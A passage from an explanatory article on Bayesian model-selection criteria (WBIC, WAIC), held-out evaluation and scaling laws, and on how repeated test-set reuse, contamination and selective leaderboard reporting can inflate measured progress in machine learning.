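where L₀ is the average training loss at the best parameters. Watanabe's WBIC estimates this sum without knowing λ. The analyst raises the likelihood to the power 1/log n, which flattens the posterior distribution, then draws parameter settings from it and averages their total training loss. These draws lie about λ log n above nL₀ on average, so the average already includes the penalty. For a regular model, WBIC is approximately half of BIC.

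WAIC is the counterpart of AIC. It scores the Bayesian prediction p*, which averages the model's density over the posterior. On AIC's scale it is

−2 Σ log p*(xᵢ) + 2V,

where V adds up, over the training examples, the posterior variance of each example's log-density. Directions in parameter space that don't affect the predictions add nothing to V, which takes the place of d. Watanabe (2010), in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion*, proved that in large samples WAIC is equivalent to Bayesian leave-one-out, even for singular models. After subtracting the loss of the best parameters from each, the leave-one-out error and the true error of the fit also add up to about 2λ/n, which is a constant. So when leave-one-out makes a fit look unusually good, the fit is in fact unusually bad.

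The correction can change conclusions. *Differentiable Causal Discovery for Singular Linear Models under Confounding* (2026) compares two graphs of cause and effect. Where the model is regular, BIC and WBIC both clearly favour the correct graph. At a singular point, the two graphs are nearly equivalent, and WBIC scores them almost equally, while BIC favours the one with fewer connections.

### Estimating the coefficient in language models

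Mathematicians have derived λ exactly for deep linear networks, but *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives only upper bounds for small nonlinear networks. For large networks, researchers estimate a local version of λ by sampling parameters near the trained values and measuring how much the loss rises.

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, did this for Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, at many stages of training. They also rounded the weights more and more coarsely until the loss had risen by 0.5. Models with higher estimated coefficients needed finer rounding, and the relation was nearly linear over much of training (R² = 0.98). This figure overstates the overall agreement because the fits leave out the stages where the relation was not linear. Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge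 that the estimates are sensitive to the sampler's settings and probably differ from the true coefficients.

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) reports a more basic problem in Pythia-1B. The standard sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so it was not measuring the neighbourhood of the trained network. Ji, Wang and Sun instead varied one component at a time and kept only draws that barely affected the predictions. The estimate then depended almost entirely on the Fisher information. It also kept growing as they gave the loss more weight, because the curvature ranges from steep to nearly flat without a gap. No single number is therefore an obvious replacement for d/2 in such a model. For now the estimates seem more useful for studying how a network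 develops than for choosing between networks.

### Why a single split replaced K folds

Cross-validation has none of these problems, since it requires no theory of the likelihood. Deep learning replaced it with a single held-out set because K folds require K training runs, and one split is precise enough when data are plentiful. At 80% accuracy, the standard error of the accuracy estimate is √(0.8 × 0.2/100), or 4 percentage points, with 100 test examples, and 0.18 points with 50,000. ImageNet has 50,000 validation images, less than 4% of the training and validation images combined. Five-fold cross-validation on the training images would lower the standard error to about 0.04 points but require five training runs.

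PyTorch offers two trained versions of ResNet-50, with accuracies of 76.1% and 80.9% on held-out images, a gap many times its standard error. AIC could only compare their training likelihoods, because both have the same number of parameters, d. A single held-out split also measures the error of the particular network that people will use, while cross-validation estimates an average over training sets. However, a single split does not show how much the result would vary if the network were trained again in the same way from a different random start.

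Held-out data also suited research funders. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) describes how the US defence research agency DARPA, after years of grand promises about AI, began in the late 1980s to give researchers public training data and score their systems on unseen data. Such a score requires only predictions, so it can be used to compare systems of any kind. To estimate generalization error, it needs enough test examples, which must be independent of the models and drawn independently from the same source as future cases.

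During training, developers typically track the loss on a validation set. With early stopping, they end training when this loss stops improving and keep the version with the lowest loss, so the validation set determines the number of training steps. They also use validation loss to choose other settings. In practice, the validation set sometimes serves as the test set. ImageNet has 100,000 test images with undisclosed labels, but *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) reports most of its results on the validation set.

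### Choosing a model before training it

For the largest language models, even one full training run per candidate is too expensive. Developers instead train many small models, measure their held-out loss and fit a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss of larger models. A common form is

loss = E + A/d^α + B/n^β,

where n counts the units of training text, called tokens, and the other constants come from the small runs. The formula has no penalty for parameters, so a larger d always lowers the predicted loss. What limits d is computation, which is roughly proportional to d × n. For a fixed budget, a larger model must train on less text.

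Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind used such fits in 2022 to argue that existing language models were too large for the amount of text they were trained on. They then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, was trained on 300 billion tokens and took about as much computation to train. This was a real test of the method, since Chinchilla was much larger than the models used in the fits. But a scaling law is an extrapolation, and the held-out loss of the small runs can't show whether the curve will keep its shape at larger scales.

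### When training loss is a test

If a language model sees each piece of text only once, its loss on each batch, measured before it updates on that batch, is a loss on new data. The training curve therefore estimates generalization error, except where text is repeated in the data. An average of the loss over many batches lags behind the current model, because it includes losses from before the model improved.

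In 1984, Philip Dawid proposed evaluating a forecasting system by having it predict each observation from the earlier ones and adding up the losses. He called this approach prequential, from "predictive" and "sequential". If the loss is minus the log of the predicted density and the predictions are Bayesian, the sum equals minus the log of the marginal likelihood, because the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of each item given those before it.

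This gives another explanation of BIC's penalty. In a regular model that includes the truth, estimating d parameters from i examples adds about d/(2i) to the expected loss on the next one. Summed from i = 1 to n, this extra loss is about (d/2) log n, half of BIC's penalty. BIC therefore penalizes a model for its poor early predictions, while AIC estimates only how well it predicts after seeing all n examples. In a singular model with Bayesian predictions, the extra loss is about λ/i per example and the sum is about λ log n. Neural network training isn't Bayesian updating, however, so a language model's summed training loss measures the performance of its whole training procedure and need not match its marginal likelihood.

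### Where the classical methods are still standard

Cross-validation remains the usual choice for datasets of a few hundred examples, especially tabular ones, because a single split gives a noisy estimate and refitting takes little compute. Even the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2021) uses K-fold cross-validation in its example on predicting house prices.

Bayesian statisticians commonly use WAIC or leave-one-out cross-validation. In 2017, Aki Vehtari, Andrew Gelman and Jonah Gabry showed how to approximate all n leave-one-out predictions from a single fit by reweighting posterior draws as if each example in turn had been left out. Their method also detects when an example is so influential that the approximation is unreliable.

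AIC remains common for comparing small regressions, including in research on neural networks. *Baby Scale* (2026) trained small language models on the speech that individual children hear, and tested whether a model's loss on a word helps predict the age at which children learn it. No regression that included these losses had a lower AIC than the one based on word frequency.

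## What does repeated use of one test set do to measured progress?

Researchers have used the best-known public test sets for years, and they build on whatever scored well before. As in cross-validation, the best of many scores tends to be slightly too optimistic. The bias can become far larger when people use earlier scores on the same test set to design new models. This effect is called adaptive overfitting.

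### Fixed models and adaptive ones

Suppose that m models are fixed before anyone sees the n test examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that at least one measured error rate is wrong by more than ε is at most 2m·exp(−2ε²n). Setting this to 5% gives

ε = √(ln(40m) / 2n).

With 10,000 test examples, ε is 1.4 percentage points for one model and 2.3 points for 1,000 models. One test set can therefore give useful estimates for many models, as long as no model depends on the others' scores.

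If they do depend on each other, the bound no longer applies. In a competition with yes-or-no labels, a competitor could submit 1,000 lists of random guesses and see the score of each. The competitor then reverses every list that scored below half, so that all 1,000 score at least 50%, and about 50.4% on average. The final submission is the majority vote of these lists on each example. Their small advantages add up, so the vote gets about 60% of the test labels right, but its accuracy on new examples is still 50%. The best of the original lists would have scored only about 51.6%.

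| Number of models (m) | Models fixed in advance: 95% bound on the error | Majority vote: inflation of the score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 points | 3 points |
| 1,000 | 2.3 points | 10 points |
| 10,000 | 2.5 points | 29 points |
| 1,000,000 | 3.0 points | 50 points |

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) analyses a version of this attack that discards the low-scoring lists instead of reversing them. The inflation grows in proportion to √(m/n) until the score nears 100%, while the bound for fixed models grows only as √(log m / n).

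### Reporting only clear improvements

The attack works because every score reveals a little information about the labels. Blum and Hardt proposed a leaderboard, the Ladder, that reveals much less. If a submission's error rate is lower than the best reported so far by more than a set margin, the Ladder reports the new rate, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best.

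With a margin of 5 points, the reported error can improve only about 20 times, however many models people submit. If a competitor follows a fixed strategy, the feedback so far determines their next submission, so the number of different models they could ever submit is limited by the number of possible feedback histories. That number is fairly small when most of the feedback is a repeat, and Hoeffding's inequality can then cover all of those models at once. This guarantee applies to the best score so far, not to the score of every submission.

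The Ladder's guarantee is loose. With 10,000 examples and 1,000 submissions, it allows an error of about 16 points even with the most favourable margin, which is more than the majority vote gains on an ordinary leaderboard. But with a million submissions, the allowed error rises only to about 19 points, whereas a majority vote of a million random lists would score nearly 100% on an ordinary leaderboard. When Blum and Hardt simulated their attack on 4,000 labels, the Ladder's error was no larger than expected from the luckiest random submission.

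They also designed a version with no margin to set, which reports a new score if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference. On 1,785 real submissions to a photo-rating competition, it produced almost the same ranking as the usual leaderboard. However, *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes a weakness in this version that leads to severe overfitting when the test set is small.

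Hardly any benchmark uses the Ladder, but Blum and Hardt thought researchers might be following it without knowing it. Researchers who use the test set only to check whether a new model clearly beats the previous best get much the same protection.

### New test sets for old benchmarks

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested whether years of reuse had spoiled CIFAR-10 and ImageNet as benchmarks. They built a new test set for each, repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 images from the larger collection that the original test set came from, matched its keywords within each class, and had two graduate students label them. For ImageNet, they collected images uploaded to Flickr in about the same years as the originals. Paid online workers judged whether each image showed its supposed class,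 and the researchers chose 10,000 images that the workers had accepted about as often as the original ones.

Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, a loss that Recht and colleagues equate with about five years of progress. They split the difference between a model's old and new scores into three parts:

- The adaptivity gap is the amount by which the old test score flatters the model, compared with its accuracy on fresh data from the original source.
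- The distribution gap is the difference between the model's true accuracy on the original source and on the new one.
- The sampling gap comes from chance in drawing the new test set. It is about 1 point at most here, so it can't explain the drops.

A single model's results cannot distinguish the first two. Comparing many models should, because later models have had more opportunity to adapt to the old test set. Gains that came from adaptation would shrink on new images, but each point gained on the old test set corresponded to 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 points on the new ImageNet set. The rankings also hardly changed. The best ImageNet model fell to third, but its accuracy of 72.2% was practically the same as the new leader's.

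The slope of 1.7 is less impressive than it looks, because models near 100% have little room to differ on an easy test and a harder test spreads them out. Recht and colleagues also compare accuracies on a probit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. On that scale, the seven CIFAR-10 models in their summary, from the oldest method to the best network, all lose between 0.42 and 0.47 units. We would expect such similar losses if the new images were simply harder for every model. This is evidence against newer models being more overfitted to the test set, though it doesn't show that they are more robust. Recht and colleagues could not rule out that adaptation had inflated all the scores by about the same amount.

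Image difficulty affects measured accuracy. When they instead chose the ImageNet candidates that workers had accepted most often, average accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original test set. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, then found that the attempt to match difficulty was biased. Only about ten workers had judged each image, so the acceptance rates were noisy. The Flickr candidates were also of lower quality on average than the already filtered ImageNet images. A candidate's high measured rate was therefore more likely to be due to chance, and its true rate was probably lower than that of the ImageNet image it matched.

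With 40 new judgements per image, the average acceptance rate was 85% for the original images and 81% for the new ones. After correcting for this bias, Engstrom and colleagues could not explain 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the average 11.7-point drop. That remainder includes the effects of any other differences between the two sets, as well as any adaptive overfitting.

### Competitions with a hidden second test set

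Competitions on the platform Kaggle offer a cleaner comparison. Kaggle usually splits the test examples at random into a public part and a private part. Competitors see their public scores throughout the competition, but the private scores determine the winner. Both parts come from the same source, so a large gap between the two scores would point to adaptive overfitting rather than a distribution shift.

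In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues examined 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. They found little sign of substantial overfitting, even in a competition with 35,000 submissions. In some competitions, the top tenth of submissions showed larger gaps between public and private test scores than chance would produce, but these gaps were typically less than 1 point. Most of the competitions with large gaps had an obvious defect. One had a non-random split, another had a public test set of 90 examples, and a third had about 4,000 examples from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for a test set.

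Some prominent benchmarks are much smaller. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organizers of the ARC Prize, a competition in abstract puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024. With 100 tasks, Hoeffding's bound is 25 points even for 10,000 models fixed in advance.

Similarity between models helps explain why larger test sets have held up. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. When models make the same mistakes, chance raises or lowers their scores together, so testing a thousand of them gives far fewer than a thousand separate chances to exploit the test set. The majority-vote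 attack, by contrast, depends on independent guesses.

### Tuning directly on the test set

These studies infer adaptive overfitting from old scores. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) deliberately produced it by choosing training settings, such as the learning rate, on the test set. They used eight network designs on each of five benchmarks, including CIFAR-10 and MRPC, a language task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same. For each design, they split the data randomly 30 times and trained 30 models with random settings on each split, which made 36,000 models across all benchmarks. They then compared the test accuracy of the model with the best validation score to that of the model with the best test score.

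The second choice can't have the lower test accuracy, since it is the best model on the test set. Its average gain over the first choice was 0.08 to 0.18 points on CIFAR-10 and about 1 to 1.6 points on MRPC, which has far fewer examples. For most designs, this gain was smaller than the variation from one run to the next. In 48% of the CIFAR-10 runs there was no gain, nearly always because both methods picked the same model. The ranking of the eight designs didn't change on CIFAR-10, and on MRPC two neighbours swapped places. The top design stayed the same on all five benchmarks.

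This holds only if everyone tunes on the test set. Tuned without the test set, one CIFAR-10 network scored 93.61% and another 93.58%. If the second alone had been tuned on the test set, it would have scored 93.71% and moved ahead. Fregonara and colleagues therefore want researchers to disclose tuning on the test set. They found the practice in the published code of several well-known models.

Their experiment also involves only mild reuse. Random search doesn't use earlier scores to choose later trials, and 30 trials is a small number, although a follow-up with 100 trials on one network gave similar results. Each gain comes from a single search, whereas results on a public benchmark reflect choices made by a whole field over several years.

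### Many criteria, many winners

Language model leaderboards often report scores on several tasks, and users may weight the tasks differently. Allouah and Duchi (2026) show in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that the Ladder can lose its protection in this setting. The Ladder works because models can beat the previous best on a single score by a clear margin only a limited number of times. With two tasks, suppose three models have error rates of 10% and 90%, 40% and 40%, and 90% and 10%. Each is the best under some weighting, so each could set a record and give its developer new information. The number of possible records can grow exponentially with the number of tasks.

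Allouah and Duchi studied how many test examples a leaderboard needs to report the best score so far, to a fixed accuracy, under any weighting of the criteria that users request. For a fixed number of criteria, the required number of examples grows like log m, where m is the number of submissions. Once the number of criteria is of order log m, the required number of examples can grow like √m. Going from 1,000 to 1,000,000 submissions doubles log m but multiplies √m by about 32. These rates are for the worst case, in which the developer uses the feedback in the most damaging way.

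To test whether real benchmarks are vulnerable, they attacked four collections of language model results. They picked two existing models and created thousands of "routers", each randomly assigning every question to one of the two. They then combined the routers that did well according to the leaderboard's feedback by majority vote, much as in the attack with random guesses. One version of the leaderboard revealed an overall score only when it set a new record. The other revealed a router's task scores only if no earlier submission had matched or beaten it on every task.

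A false winner is a final router that ranks first on the reused test questions but not on held-out ones. False winners appeared in 95% of trials with the multi-task feedback and in 49% with the single score. The 49% is an average across benchmarks, whose rates ranged from under 1% to 76%. No final router ranked first on the held-out questions.

Nobody develops models by assigning questions at random, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem occurs in ordinary development. Their result is consistent with the reassuring evidence from ImageNet and Kaggle, but it is a good reason not to extend that evidence to leaderboards with many tasks, particularly when companies have a lot to gain from a high rank.

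### When the questions are in the training data

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It can spoil even a model's first score because it requires no feedback from a leaderboard. Language models are especially prone to it because developers train them on text from the internet, where many benchmarks are public.

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tested whether models do as well on new problems as on GSM8k, a popular set of school mathematics problems. They paid people to write 1,205 new problems of the same kind, called GSM1k, and kept them private. People could hardly tell the two sets apart, and in 15 minutes they solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old ones. Yet some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new set. Models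 that assigned a higher probability to the text of the old problems tended to have larger drops, which suggests partial memorization. The best models of the time showed little or no drop, and even the most affected could solve many new problems. Phi-2, a small model, lost 6 points but still solved more than half of them.

In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks taken from public software projects. All the leading models that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original human fix or details of the problem statement for some tasks. The company also examined 138 tasks that its models often failed and judged that 59% of them had faulty tests or descriptions. Contamination was therefore raising scores while faulty tasks were lowering them, so a small gain on the benchmark no longer meant much.

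### When developers publish only the best score

Selective reporting can inflate scores even if every test question is new. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. It found that a few companies could test many versions privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

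Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The difference is well within the margin of error of about 21 points either way. Because scores vary this much by chance, picking the best of several versions inflates the result. If 27 equally good versions had scores this uncertain, the best would score about 20 points too high on average. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, but readers can check this calculation themselves.

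LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that all developers may test several versions, and that the selection bias vanishes quickly as new users vote. Fresh votes do correct a lucky score, provided the old votes don't keep too much weight. However, the first published rank may get the most attention.

### Rankings and scores

Moritz Hardt, who devised the Ladder with Avrim Blum, argues in his 2026 book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that people should trust a benchmark's ranking of models more than its scores. His prime example is ImageNet, where accuracies fell by more than 11 points on the new images but the ranking barely changed.

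One reason to expect this is that a harder test set lowers every model's score. When models share most of their errors, they also share most of the chance variation in their scores, which cancels when we compare them. If two models differ in correctness on 15% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, the standard error of the gap between their scores is at most 0.17 points. If their errors were independent, they would differ on 38% of the images, and the standard error could be as high as 0.28 points.

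Hardt thinks the argument is weaker for language models. ImageNet entrants mostly trained on the same images, so the ranking compared their methods. Language model developers choose their own training data, and some include much more practice on the kinds of task found in benchmarks. Hardt, Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and Florian Dorner call this "training on the test task". It can change how models rank, but it differs from contamination because the training data need not include the test questions. When the three researchers gave older and newer models the same extra training on a benchmark's task, the newer models lost most of their advantage over older ones trained with similar amounts of computation.

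When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's additional training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test built from similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. A developer with more Arena data could therefore have its model ranked above another that is just as good at everything else. On benchmarks with many tasks, the ranking also depends on how much weight each task gets.
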